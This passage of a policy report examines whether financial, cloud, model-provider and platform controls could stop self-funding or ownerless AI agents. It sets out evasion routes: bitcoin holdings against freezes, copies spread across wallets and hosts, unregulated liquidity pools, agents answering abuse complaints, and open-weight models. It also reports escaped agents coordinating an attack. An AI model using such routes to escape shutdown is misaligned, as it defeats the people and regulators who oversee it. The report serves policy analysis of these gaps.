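An agent could protect itself from a freeze by keeping most of its money in a currency with no issuer. Wu describes an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute put 9,000 scenarios involving money to 36 leading models, without suggesting any currency. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin for long-term savings 79% of the time. The institute promotes bitcoin, so it is not a neutral source, but the strategy makes sense. If Agent B has $300 and spends $20 a day, it could keep $280 in bitcoin and convert $20 each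 morning, so that a freeze would cost it one day's budget. However, a 10% fall in bitcoin's price would cost it $28.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became law on 18 July 2025, makes this ability to freeze tokens a legal requirement. Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026) explains that US issuers of payment stablecoins (tokens redeemable for a fixed amount, such as a dollar) will generally need approval from a federal or state regulator. They must also be able to carry out any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or burn tokens or block their transfer. Under U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), such an order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the United States unless that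 company can and will obey these orders.

Most of this has yet to take effect. Issuing stablecoins without authorisation becomes illegal on 18 January 2027, and exchanges must stop dealing in non-compliant stablecoins on 18 July 2028 (Legal 500, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, finished its main rule in October 2026 but left out money laundering and sanctions (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework*). The Treasury proposed rules on those subjects in April, and by 19 November it had sent its anti-money-laundering standards to the White House for final approval (Keely, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*, 2026).

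The April proposal would treat issuers as financial institutions, requiring them to run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records, report suspicious transactions and check sanctions lists. King & Spalding's *Stablecoin Issuers as Banks* notes that the freezing duties go further than any that apply to banks. A stablecoin issuer would have to act on tokens that have passed to people it has never dealt with, while a bank controls only the accounts it holds. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) confirm that lawful orders would cover this "secondary market", which includes an agent's payments to its host.

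The identity checks would be much narrower. In June, regulators proposed that issuers verify only their direct customers, and rejected as unfeasible a duty to check every holder (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). Circle would therefore have no duty to find out who made Agent B, or even that Agent B is a program, though it would have to freeze Agent B's tokens if a court ordered it to.

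Someone else has to find the wallet before a stablecoin issuer can act on it. Issuers would have to act only on wallets or tokens that they can identify with reasonable particularity, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026). If Agent D had 50 copies with a wallet each, an order would need to list all 50 wallets, and the copies could move their money before a judge signed it. Because the blockchain publicly records each move, investigators can follow the tokens to the new wallets and ask for another order, but each round takes them far longer than it takes the agent.

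The Act also leaves a way around regulated exchanges. Its definition of a service provider excludes blockchain protocols and people who merely contribute to a liquidity pool, a shared stock of tokens that software uses to make trades. Agent B could probably do its morning conversion through such a pool without using any business that the Act covers.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The 2021 guidance on virtual assets from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, also places duties on intermediaries such as exchanges, but not on people who pay each other directly from their own wallets. Under FATF's "travel rule", these companies should pass on the names of the sender and recipient with each transfer, though countries may require less information for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros. The average payment through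 Coinbase's facilitator is less than 1/3,000 of that threshold.

FATF does not treat software as a business, but says that a person who keeps control or sufficient influence over a service that moves other people's money may have the same duties as a business. This could apply to the maker of an agent that runs an exchange, but would not apply to the maker of Agent B, which only spends its own earnings.

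FATF is increasingly worried about stablecoins. In a 2025 report that FinCEN and OFAC quote, it cited estimates that most illicit activity on blockchains now uses them. US policy does not fully reflect this concern. In November 2026, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers and to apply the requirement to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

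### Exchanges, sellers of computing and hosts

Most regulation applies where tokens are exchanged for ordinary money. Allen and colleagues trace this in the United States to FinCEN guidance from 2013, which counts exchanges as money transmitters but not people who only spend cryptocurrency. An agent that pays another agent from its own wallet may never deal with an exchange.

The people around the agent usually need an exchange. Agent B's maker needs one to turn profits into dollars, and its host needs one if the electricity company won't take stablecoins. If an exchange traces the host's deposits to a fraudulent agent, it can close the host's account, which gives the host a good reason to drop the agent. This pressure is indirect, and it starts only after somebody has linked the agent's wallet to a crime.

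Exchanges are also more fragile than the blockchains they serve. Wu notes that an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 took down Coinbase and several other platforms within minutes, while Bitcoin and Ethereum kept running. If every exchange were switched off, agents could still trade tokens with each other as long as someone wanted the tokens.

An agent that never needs dollars still needs computing, which it could buy from Conway Cloud or from networks of independent owners who rent out their machines for tokens. These networks are smaller than they look. io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but Wu found that only 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. Some networks also depend on subsidies. Chutes, which sells the use of AI models, pays its suppliers 20 to 40 times more in token rewards than it earns from customers. An agent that relies on such a network may face much higher prices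 when the rewards shrink.

Whoever sells the computing, a particular machine has to run the agent, and its operator can turn it off without touching the wallet.

| Agent | Issuer freezes its tokens | Exchange refuses service | Host shuts down the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (shopping assistant) | Rarely matters, since it pays by bank or card | Rarely matters | Stops the assistant but leaves the owner's money alone |
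| B (self-funding, known maker) | Blocks its stablecoins but not any bitcoin | Makes it harder for the maker to take profits | Stops it until the maker finds another host |
| C (maker dead or gone) | Blocks its stablecoins but not any bitcoin | Has little direct effect, since nobody is taking profits | Probably stops it for good |
| D (ownerless copies) | Works one wallet at a time | Mainly affects the copies' suppliers | Stops one copy |

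### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

*The Agent Economy* argues that permissionless payment separates an independent agent from a tool, because an agent with its own keys needs no human to hold its account. Smart contracts would replace the courts by holding the buyer's payment and releasing it on proof that the work is done. Agents would also bid for computing power with funds from their wallets, and use it to earn money for more.

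Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet automates payment but makes an agent no harder to shut down. They concede that blockchain payments are hard to censor and that blockchains treat a program's transactions the same as a person's, which matters if someone wants to block an agent's payments in particular.

Suppose Agent B depends on a bank, a model company and a host, and each has an independent 50% chance of cutting it off when asked. The agent's chance of surviving all three is

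$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

Replacing the bank with a wallet that nobody freezes doubles the agent's chance of success to 25%. That is a real gain in independence, but the agent still usually fails, so Allen and colleagues seem closer to the truth for now. *The Agent Economy* would have a much better case if agents could also buy plenty of computing from sellers who never refuse.

Whether anyone should build such agents is a separate question. According to Peaster and Christopher, when Vitalik Buterin criticised the *Automaton*, the developer Nader Dabit replied that progress in cryptocurrency has mostly come from people who released something odd before others saw its point. In that reply, Dabit defended the experiment but did not address who should be accountable for the results.

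### Tornado Cash and software that nobody can change

Governments have already tried to stop Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as one ether, into a pool of identical deposits and keeps a secret code. The user can later withdraw one ether to a new address by proving cryptographically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main pools, so nobody could alter them or turn them off.

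OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the sanctioned addresses, but nobody could freeze the ether. The project's website went offline, but the contracts kept working for anyone who knew how to reach them directly. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the sanctions caused an immediate and lasting fall in activity on Tornado Cash.

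Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The 1977 sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner must be able to keep others from using it. It held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could keep others from using them, and North Korean hackers could continue to do so even under sanctions.

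The Treasury also argued that the code counted as a contract or a service, both of which its regulations treat as property. The court disagreed, reasoning that a contract needs an agreement between at least two parties, and here there was no second party. A service needs someone to perform it, and the code was only a tool. The judges accepted that this left a gap in the law but said Congress would have to fill it. The ruling did not cover smart contracts that someone could still change. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

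Two of the software's developers were still convicted. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Allen and colleagues explain that the legal argument depended on the work of running the service, not on writing code that nobody could change.

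That argument also applies to Agent B, whose maker set it up and may still maintain it. It is harder to apply to Agent D, which finds and pays for its own servers. The sanctions problem applies here too, because a law that blocks the property of foreign persons may not cover an agent that nobody owns, however much harm it does.

The court's reasoning about property probably would not protect the bitcoin or the server the agent uses, though. Whoever has the key to a wallet can keep everyone else from spending its bitcoin, and a host can keep a program off its server. A person can own bitcoin or a server, so an authority could seek to seize the bitcoin or order the host to act.

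The two kinds of software also have very different running costs. Thousands of computers store Tornado Cash's contracts as part of running Ethereum, so the contracts would remain even if nobody used them for a year. Users pay the fee each time they run one. An AI agent needs a model running on particular machines, and someone has to keep paying for them. Even the cheaper version of Bottleneck Labs' agents, at about $41 a day, would use up $300 in just over a week. Moving a large model into a smart contract would mean it no longer depended on a single host, but every computer on the network would have to repeat its calculations, and that would cost far more than any agent has earned. An agent's wallet can be as hard to alter as Tornado Cash, but someone can still stop the agent by shutting down the hardware that runs its model.

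## Identity rules and terms for rented computing

The owner of an agent's hardware, usually a cloud company, can switch it off. An agent can do without a bank or a model company, but it always needs a processor. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) point out that rented computing also allows more control than chip exports, because a seller can't retrieve an exported chip but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

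The company first has to know which customer to cut off. Most proposals for checking cloud customers are aimed at people who train large AI models. But an agent runs a finished model, which takes far less computing than training and looks much like other business use.

### Why agents are hard to spot

Training a language model takes roughly $6ND$ calculations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Running it takes roughly $2N$ per token. The busiest Bottleneck Labs agent took in 321 million tokens in 24 hours. If its model used 100 billion parameters at a time, that day's work needed about

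$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 3.21 \times 10^{8} \approx 6.4 \times 10^{19}$$

calculations. A common estimate for training GPT-4 is $2 \times 10^{25}$, so the agent would need more than 850 years to use as much. The parameter count is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave the agent decades away.

Agent B, the self-funding agent with a known maker, rents even less computing. The model company's chips do nearly all of its computing, and its own server only has to store files, send requests and wake up on schedule. To the host, it would look like a small website. Agent D, the group of ownerless copies, rents the chips that run its model, but companies with their own chatbots do the same.

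Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers. This is difficult because online shops routinely start extra servers when traffic rises and shut them down at night. A host would need some further sign, such as a day-old account that spends its whole balance on servers that then open accounts elsewhere.

Egan and Heim explain that cloud companies know which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they bill for them, but privacy terms generally keep the companies from seeing what the customer does with them. Some companies also sell "confidential computing", which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

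### Checks on the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer (KYC) checks for anyone who rents enough computing to train a leading model. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. A cloud company would convert each customer's chip-hours into a running total of calculations, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access.

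The checks resemble a bank's, with a few additions. The company would ask what the computing was for and whether the customer was subletting it, then watch for use that didn't match the answers. It would report customers to the government if they had certain risk factors, such as being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or requesting far more computing than leading models need. It would also keep a record of customers it refused.

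Egan and Heim expected identity checks on customers renting computing power to cost little because they would affect few people. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and a customer usually has to negotiate for them with a sales team. Most customers would be either far below the threshold for checks or well over it.

A developer might still try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several accounts, as bank customers did when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to compare customer records, perhaps with cryptographic methods that reveal only the matches. US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, however.

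Splitting is inconvenient for someone training a model, because the chips work best in one tightly connected cluster. It barely hinders Agent D, whose copies can work separately. A thousand copies as busy as the Bottleneck agent would together pass the GPT-4 threshold in about ten months, but no cloud company would notice unless all the copies rented from it under the same name.

Egan and Heim deliberately left the computing used to run models out of their proposal, but in a footnote they consider an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing to copy itself. They say cloud companies should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. A threshold at GPT-4's level would do nothing to stop such a worm. Their suggestion to combine detailed checks on the largest customers with light checks on everyone else might help, because the light checks would apply when an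 agent rented its first server.

### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2021, President Trump had already ordered the US Commerce Department to introduce something close to these light checks. US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning rented servers, storage and other basic computing, would have to verify their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September but then produced no rule, according to Mayer Brown (2024). It finally published a draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024.

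The department was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers. MeriTalk quotes the department's complaint about the "temporary registration and ease of replacement" of these services. A hacker can abandon a server before investigators arrive and rent another, and Agent D would survive the same way.

Under the draft, each provider would have to set up a customer identification programme. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that providers would track the identities of all customers but verify only the foreign ones. The records would include each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and IP addresses. Digital Policy Alert (2024) adds that providers would keep these records for two years, certify their programmes annually and plan for failed verifications. Some providers could earn an exemption by following good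 security practices.

Resellers, which buy computing from a large provider and sell it on, were a particular concern. According to Mayer Brown, they generally don't track who their customers are. The draft would require foreign resellers of American computing to run the same checks. US providers would have to make sure they do so, report malicious activity, and stop dealing with resellers involved in it.

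President Biden's 2023 order on AI created a separate duty. Greenberg Traurig's *Cloud Services Compliance* explains that providers would have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict customers from particular jurisdictions, according to Arnold &amp; Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

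An American host would have to verify the identity of Agent B's maker if the maker were French, but only record it if the maker were American. Agent D has no nationality and no documents, so its best chance would be to pose as an American. To catch that, a host would need a way to test whether customers are American, and honest Americans would have to pass the test too.

### Objections, and what became of the proposal

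Many of the companies that would have to carry out the checks opposed them. SIIA (2024), a trade association whose nearly 400 members include cloud companies, supported the fight against cyber threats but called the draft legally inconsistent, too broad in its definitions and burdensome. The US Chamber of Commerce (2024) also accepted the security aim in its comments. The i2Coalition, which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" and asked the department to reconsider.

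These groups were protecting their members from a new expense, but the expense is real. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. The burden would also fall unevenly on cloud customers. A $2 identity check would be negligible for someone renting $50,000 worth of chips, but it would add a fifth to the first month's bill for a $10 server.

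The privacy objection is harder to answer. *U.S. "Know Your Customer" Proposal*, a news item shared on a privacy forum, warned that the rule would end anonymous use of the cloud and noted that it covered even free services. A dissident who runs a website on an American server may have good reason not to show anyone a passport. The draft would have required providers to verify foreign customers like this one, while a competent criminal could evade the check by using a front.

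The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, which Mondaq (2024) says would have given providers a year to comply. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) still listed the draft as "processing consultation" in April 2026, two years after comments closed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which was the basis for the reports on training. Trump's 2021 order remained in effect, and a March 2025 White House notice cited it. The department could therefore revive the identity checks without waiting for Congress. Until it does, US cloud companies seem to have no general duty to verify their customers.

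### The November 2026 chip rule

Chinese companies that could not legally buy the best American chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. On 15 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop this practice, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later.

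Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing to certain foreign-linked companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's maximum computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

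Several provisions make the rule hard to avoid. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that already has the chips may need a licence if it starts renting them to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in importing them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that renting through an intermediary counts, and that exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. Data centres that already supplied these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

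This gives data centres abroad a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, which is much of what Egan and Heim wanted. But it does little about agents, because it counts only computing for companies with a particular headquarters or parent, and Agent D has neither. Even if Agent D did count, and each copy needed eight H100s, more than 90 copies could run in one data centre without reaching the threshold.

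The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to say export rules didn't cover providing computing as a service. The department had also pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed authority from Congress to regulate that service.

### The Remote Access Security Act

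The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Lawler, who later helped draft the Stop Rogue AI Act, brought it to the floor (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would extend export controls to "remote access", which it defines as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from another location (US House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Commerce Department could require a licence if it found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill would therefore let the department regulate the rental of computing directly, whereas the November rule mostly regulates it through the chips.

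A Senate version is narrower. According to Senator McCormick's office (2025), it covers "persons of concern" from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, such as a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips abroad.

WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had not become law. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its main idea may survive in the annual defence bill, to which lawmakers want to add chip controls, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Under one proposal they describe, US companies could never sell China the most advanced chips or let Chinese customers use them remotely. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, notes that the House version of the defence bill had no comparable provisions.

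| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it concerns | Would it catch a single agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's threshold | Proposal | Customers who use as much computing as training GPT-4 took | No |
| Egan and Heim's light checks | Proposal | All cloud customers | Possibly, when it signs up |
| 2024 draft rule | Apparently stalled | Mainly foreign customers of US providers | Possibly, if it can't pass as American |
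| November 2026 chip rule | In force | Data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese and certain other companies | No |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Foreign users of controlled chips | Unlikely, and not if it has no foreign user |

### What cloud contracts allow

For now, a cloud company's power over agents comes mainly from its contracts. As of 2025, a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, needed a valid email address and a means of payment to open an account. The customer was responsible for everything that happened under the account, including things they hadn't authorised. Agent B's maker is therefore answerable to AWS for the agent, even without a clause about AI. Once the account is open, software can rent and configure servers without further human help, as it does for many ordinary customers.

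AWS could suspend an account as soon as it notified the customer, if it decided that the customer's use might be fraudulent, create a security risk, harm other customers or expose AWS to liability. Google Cloud's terms normally gave a customer who broke its acceptable use policy 24 hours to fix the problem after Google asked, though Google could act at once if other customers were at risk. Neither company needed a court order or proof of a crime.

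Suppose Agent B starts sending phishing emails. A complaint would typically lead to a suspension like this:

1. A recipient finds the sending server's internet address in the email's technical headers and looks up which company controls it.
2. The recipient sends that company's abuse team the email, the address and the exact time.
3. The abuse team works out which account was using the address at that time. The time matters because cloud companies give the same address to one customer after another.
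4. The team forwards the complaint to the account holder, or isolates the server immediately if the danger is serious.
5. The account holder fixes the problem or disputes the complaint. AWS asked for a reply within 24 hours.
6. If the reply is missing or unconvincing, the company suspends the server or the whole account.

If a server is rented through a reseller, the cloud company may know only the reseller and have to pass the complaint on. If the reseller ignores the complaint, the cloud company can shut down the server or cut off the reseller, along with all its other customers.

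This process works reasonably well for Agent B, whose maker gets the complaint and can correct the agent or turn it off. But if the agent reads the account's email, it may answer first, apologizing politely and promising to stop. An abuse team that handles thousands of complaints might accept that reply. If the maker is dead, as with Agent C, the agent may be the only one left to reply.

Giving Agent D 24 hours' notice of suspension would warn it to copy itself somewhere else. Immediate suspension avoids this but leads to more mistakes. For example, a competitor could send false complaints about Agent B, and Agent B's maker might lose several days' sales before a human at the cloud company looked at the evidence.

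Some hosts, like Conway Cloud, ask for much less information at sign-up. Njalla, a host that caters to privacy-minded customers, has let people open an account with an email or chat address and pay in cryptocurrency. These hosts can still shut down a server after a complaint, but they can't tell a victim who rented it or easily recognise a customer that returns with a new address and wallet.

### Does partial control help?

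If the large cloud companies refuse Agent D, it can try small hosts, resellers, foreign providers or a home computer. Egan and Heim warned that strict US rules could drive privacy-minded customers to countries with weaker ones. They hoped for international standards, and thought the US could ultimately enforce them by withholding chips.

Home computers are of limited use to Agent D because somebody has to buy each machine, plug it in and pay the electricity bill. A machine that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs about $2 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Because there is no cloud account to suspend, an agent on a home computer may last a long time, but it can't expand to another home without a willing person.

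Small and foreign hosts are a more serious gap, though using them may cost more. Suppose an eight-chip server that can run a large open-weight model costs $16 an hour, or $384 a day. If hosts that don't check customers' identities charge a quarter more, each copy of Agent D has to earn another $96 a day. Few agents have earned close to that much. The same surcharge would hardly matter to Agent B, since it would add $2.50 a month to the cost of a $10-a-month server.

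So it may make more sense to check customers who rent powerful chips than everyone who rents a server. A government could require verified identification from anyone who rents eight advanced chips for more than a week. That is far below Egan and Heim's threshold and would affect many small companies and researchers, but it would not affect the dissident's website. Agent D could respond by renting for six days at a time, so hosts would need to compare records. It could also switch to a smaller model that runs on one chip, but it would then do worse work and probably earn less.

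Customer checks don't help if an agent steals its computing power, as the one Symantec caught did. The owner of a hijacked server can turn it off, but only after noticing that someone else is using it.

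## Terms of model providers and online platforms

An agent with a server still needs a language model and somewhere to sell its work. Terms of service already allow the model provider to close the agent's account, and a marketplace or website to block the agent.

### What model companies allow

Model companies can spot an agent much more easily than cloud companies can, because they receive every request it makes. Each time an *Automaton* wakes, it sends the model its balance and recent history, which is enough for a reviewer or an automated filter to recognize the customer as a self-funding agent.

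At the end of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all let customers build agents. Their rules concerned what the agent did, and none of the three had a general ban on agents that earn or spend money.

| Company (late 2025) | Limits most relevant to agents | Identity checks | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fraud, spam or hacking; expert review of some consumer advice on law, health and finance | No general document check for business customers, but a ban on companies majority-owned from China and certain other countries | For breaking the rules, with an appeal |
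| OpenAI | No high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment and insurance without human review | Government ID to unlock some advanced models | For breaking the rules, legal reasons or risk of harm, with an appeal |
| Google | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as finance and housing without human supervision | A Google account, plus billing details for paid use | In stages, from a warning through usage limits to closure |

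OpenAI's check was the strictest of the three on identity. One person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This makes a closed account harder to replace, although it does not limit the number of agents, since a thousand copies can share one account. If OpenAI closed that account and each replacement every ten days, the agents would need at least nine people's documents in each 90-day period. After that, they would probably still need new people, because OpenAI is unlikely to accept someone it has already banned.

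Providers can also suspend accounts too late to prevent harm. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers broke the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told the model they were testing a client's defences. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

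Resellers make it harder for model companies to single out an agent, as they do for cloud companies. A model company that knows only the reseller, Conway Cloud, could ask it to drop one agent, or could itself cut off every agent that Conway Cloud serves.

Closing accounts doesn't help when the agents belong to the model company itself. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the July attack on Hugging Face, and that about 700 carried it out. The agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests, so OpenAI had no customer account to close.

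### The limit set by open-weight models

An agent that runs an open-weight model on its own server has no account that a model provider could suspend. The model's developer can attach conditions to the licence and sue a known company that breaks them, but it can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

An agent loses little ability by switching to an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight and closed models using benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. He estimated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.

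Running the model is the larger obstacle. The eight-chip server described earlier costs $384 a day, nearly three times the $135 a day that Bottleneck Labs' agents spent on models. Three agents sharing the server would pay $128 each, if it could handle all their requests. Agent D, the group of ownerless copies, could therefore run its own model for about the price of a commercial one, but Agent B, the self-funding agent with a known maker, would struggle to do so alone.

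Agent B would more likely pay per request to use an open-weight model through one of the many companies that host them. That is cheap, but Agent B would again have an account that the hosting company can close. Unlike a closed model, the same open-weight model may be available from dozens of companies, so a ban by one achieves little unless the others hear about it and act too.

### How websites recognise an agent

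Websites can look for agents in three ways. The oldest relies on agents to identify themselves. A program that requests a web page normally sends a label, called a user agent string, that names the software. The website can publish a robots.txt file that lists which pages programs with particular labels should avoid. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* reports that in September 2026 Amazon's file listed 99 named programs that should avoid the entire site. But a program can ignore the file or send a false label.

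Signed requests make an agent's label hard to forge. In Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare has promoted, the company that operates an agent publishes a public key on its website. The agent signs each request and includes an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse the signature later. The site receiving the request checks the signature against the public key and decides whether to admit the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests this way in 2025. The signature shows which company runs the agent, but not whether a shopper authorised a particular purchase. To check that, the site would need the kind of credential described in the section on identity checks. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to identify it.

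A website can still look for signs of automation, such as visits from data-centre addresses, forms filled in too quickly, or a mouse that jumps between buttons without crossing the space between them. These signs work best against an agent that runs in a data centre, and less well against one that works inside its owner's browser, on the owner's home connection and logged in to the owner's account. Someone who uses assistive software may also look more like a program than a well-made agent does.

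Meta's shopping agent, Muse, shows how these methods combine. Meta gave it no label of its own and said its browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Amazon therefore could not refuse it by name in robots.txt, but identified it anyway, presumably from other signs, and blocked it on 20 September.

Terms of service set out what users may do once they have access to a platform. Amazon told shoppers who used Meta's agent, Muse, that an unauthorised agent broke its Conditions of Use, which the shoppers, but not Meta, had accepted. Since February 2026, eBay has barred AI agents from placing orders without human review unless they have eBay's permission. Agents that sell may also face identity checks. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, can ask a freelancer for government ID and a video check, which Agent B could pass only with its maker's help.

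### Amazon v. Perplexity

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them, so Amazon tried to use a hacking law against Perplexity, whose Comet web browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the two companies agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, but that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025, after technical blocks and a letter ordering Perplexity to stop had failed.

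Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company suing under the CFAA must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. The company must also prove losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

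The dispute turned on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks it to find a product, and the browser on the user's computer opens Amazon's website.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next.
4. The browser carries them out, using the user's Amazon account.

Perplexity argued that it never entered Amazon's computers, because its servers communicated only with the user's browser. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* explains that Perplexity compared the Assistant to the feature that fills in a shopper's address automatically. In Perplexity's view, the shopper had every right to use the account and had merely chosen software to help. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers controlled the Assistant, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's, and that Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out.

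An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), helped Amazon. A company had logged in to Facebook with its users' permission, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this permission was no longer enough after Facebook had sent the company a letter telling it to stop. On 9 March 2026 the district judge, Maxine Chesney, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon while Amazon's case continued. Chesney thought Amazon was likely to win but called it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

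The appeals court put that order on hold about a week later. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026), its judges seemed doubtful at the June hearing that an agent could gain authorised access through its users. They still ruled for Perplexity on 4 August, but on a different ground. They reasoned that "access" under the CFAA means entering a computer system, and that the shopper had entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help. They therefore did not have to decide whether a shopper's permission can override the website's refusal.

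Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, partly because Amazon's broad reading of the law could make criminals of ordinary users. They limited the decision to the facts before them and expected the law to change with the technology.

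On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider. The lawsuit continues in the district court, where Amazon has amended its complaint. Eslinger reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) that the judge at a November hearing thought at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December the judge dismissed some of Amazon's claims but allowed those about Comet on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

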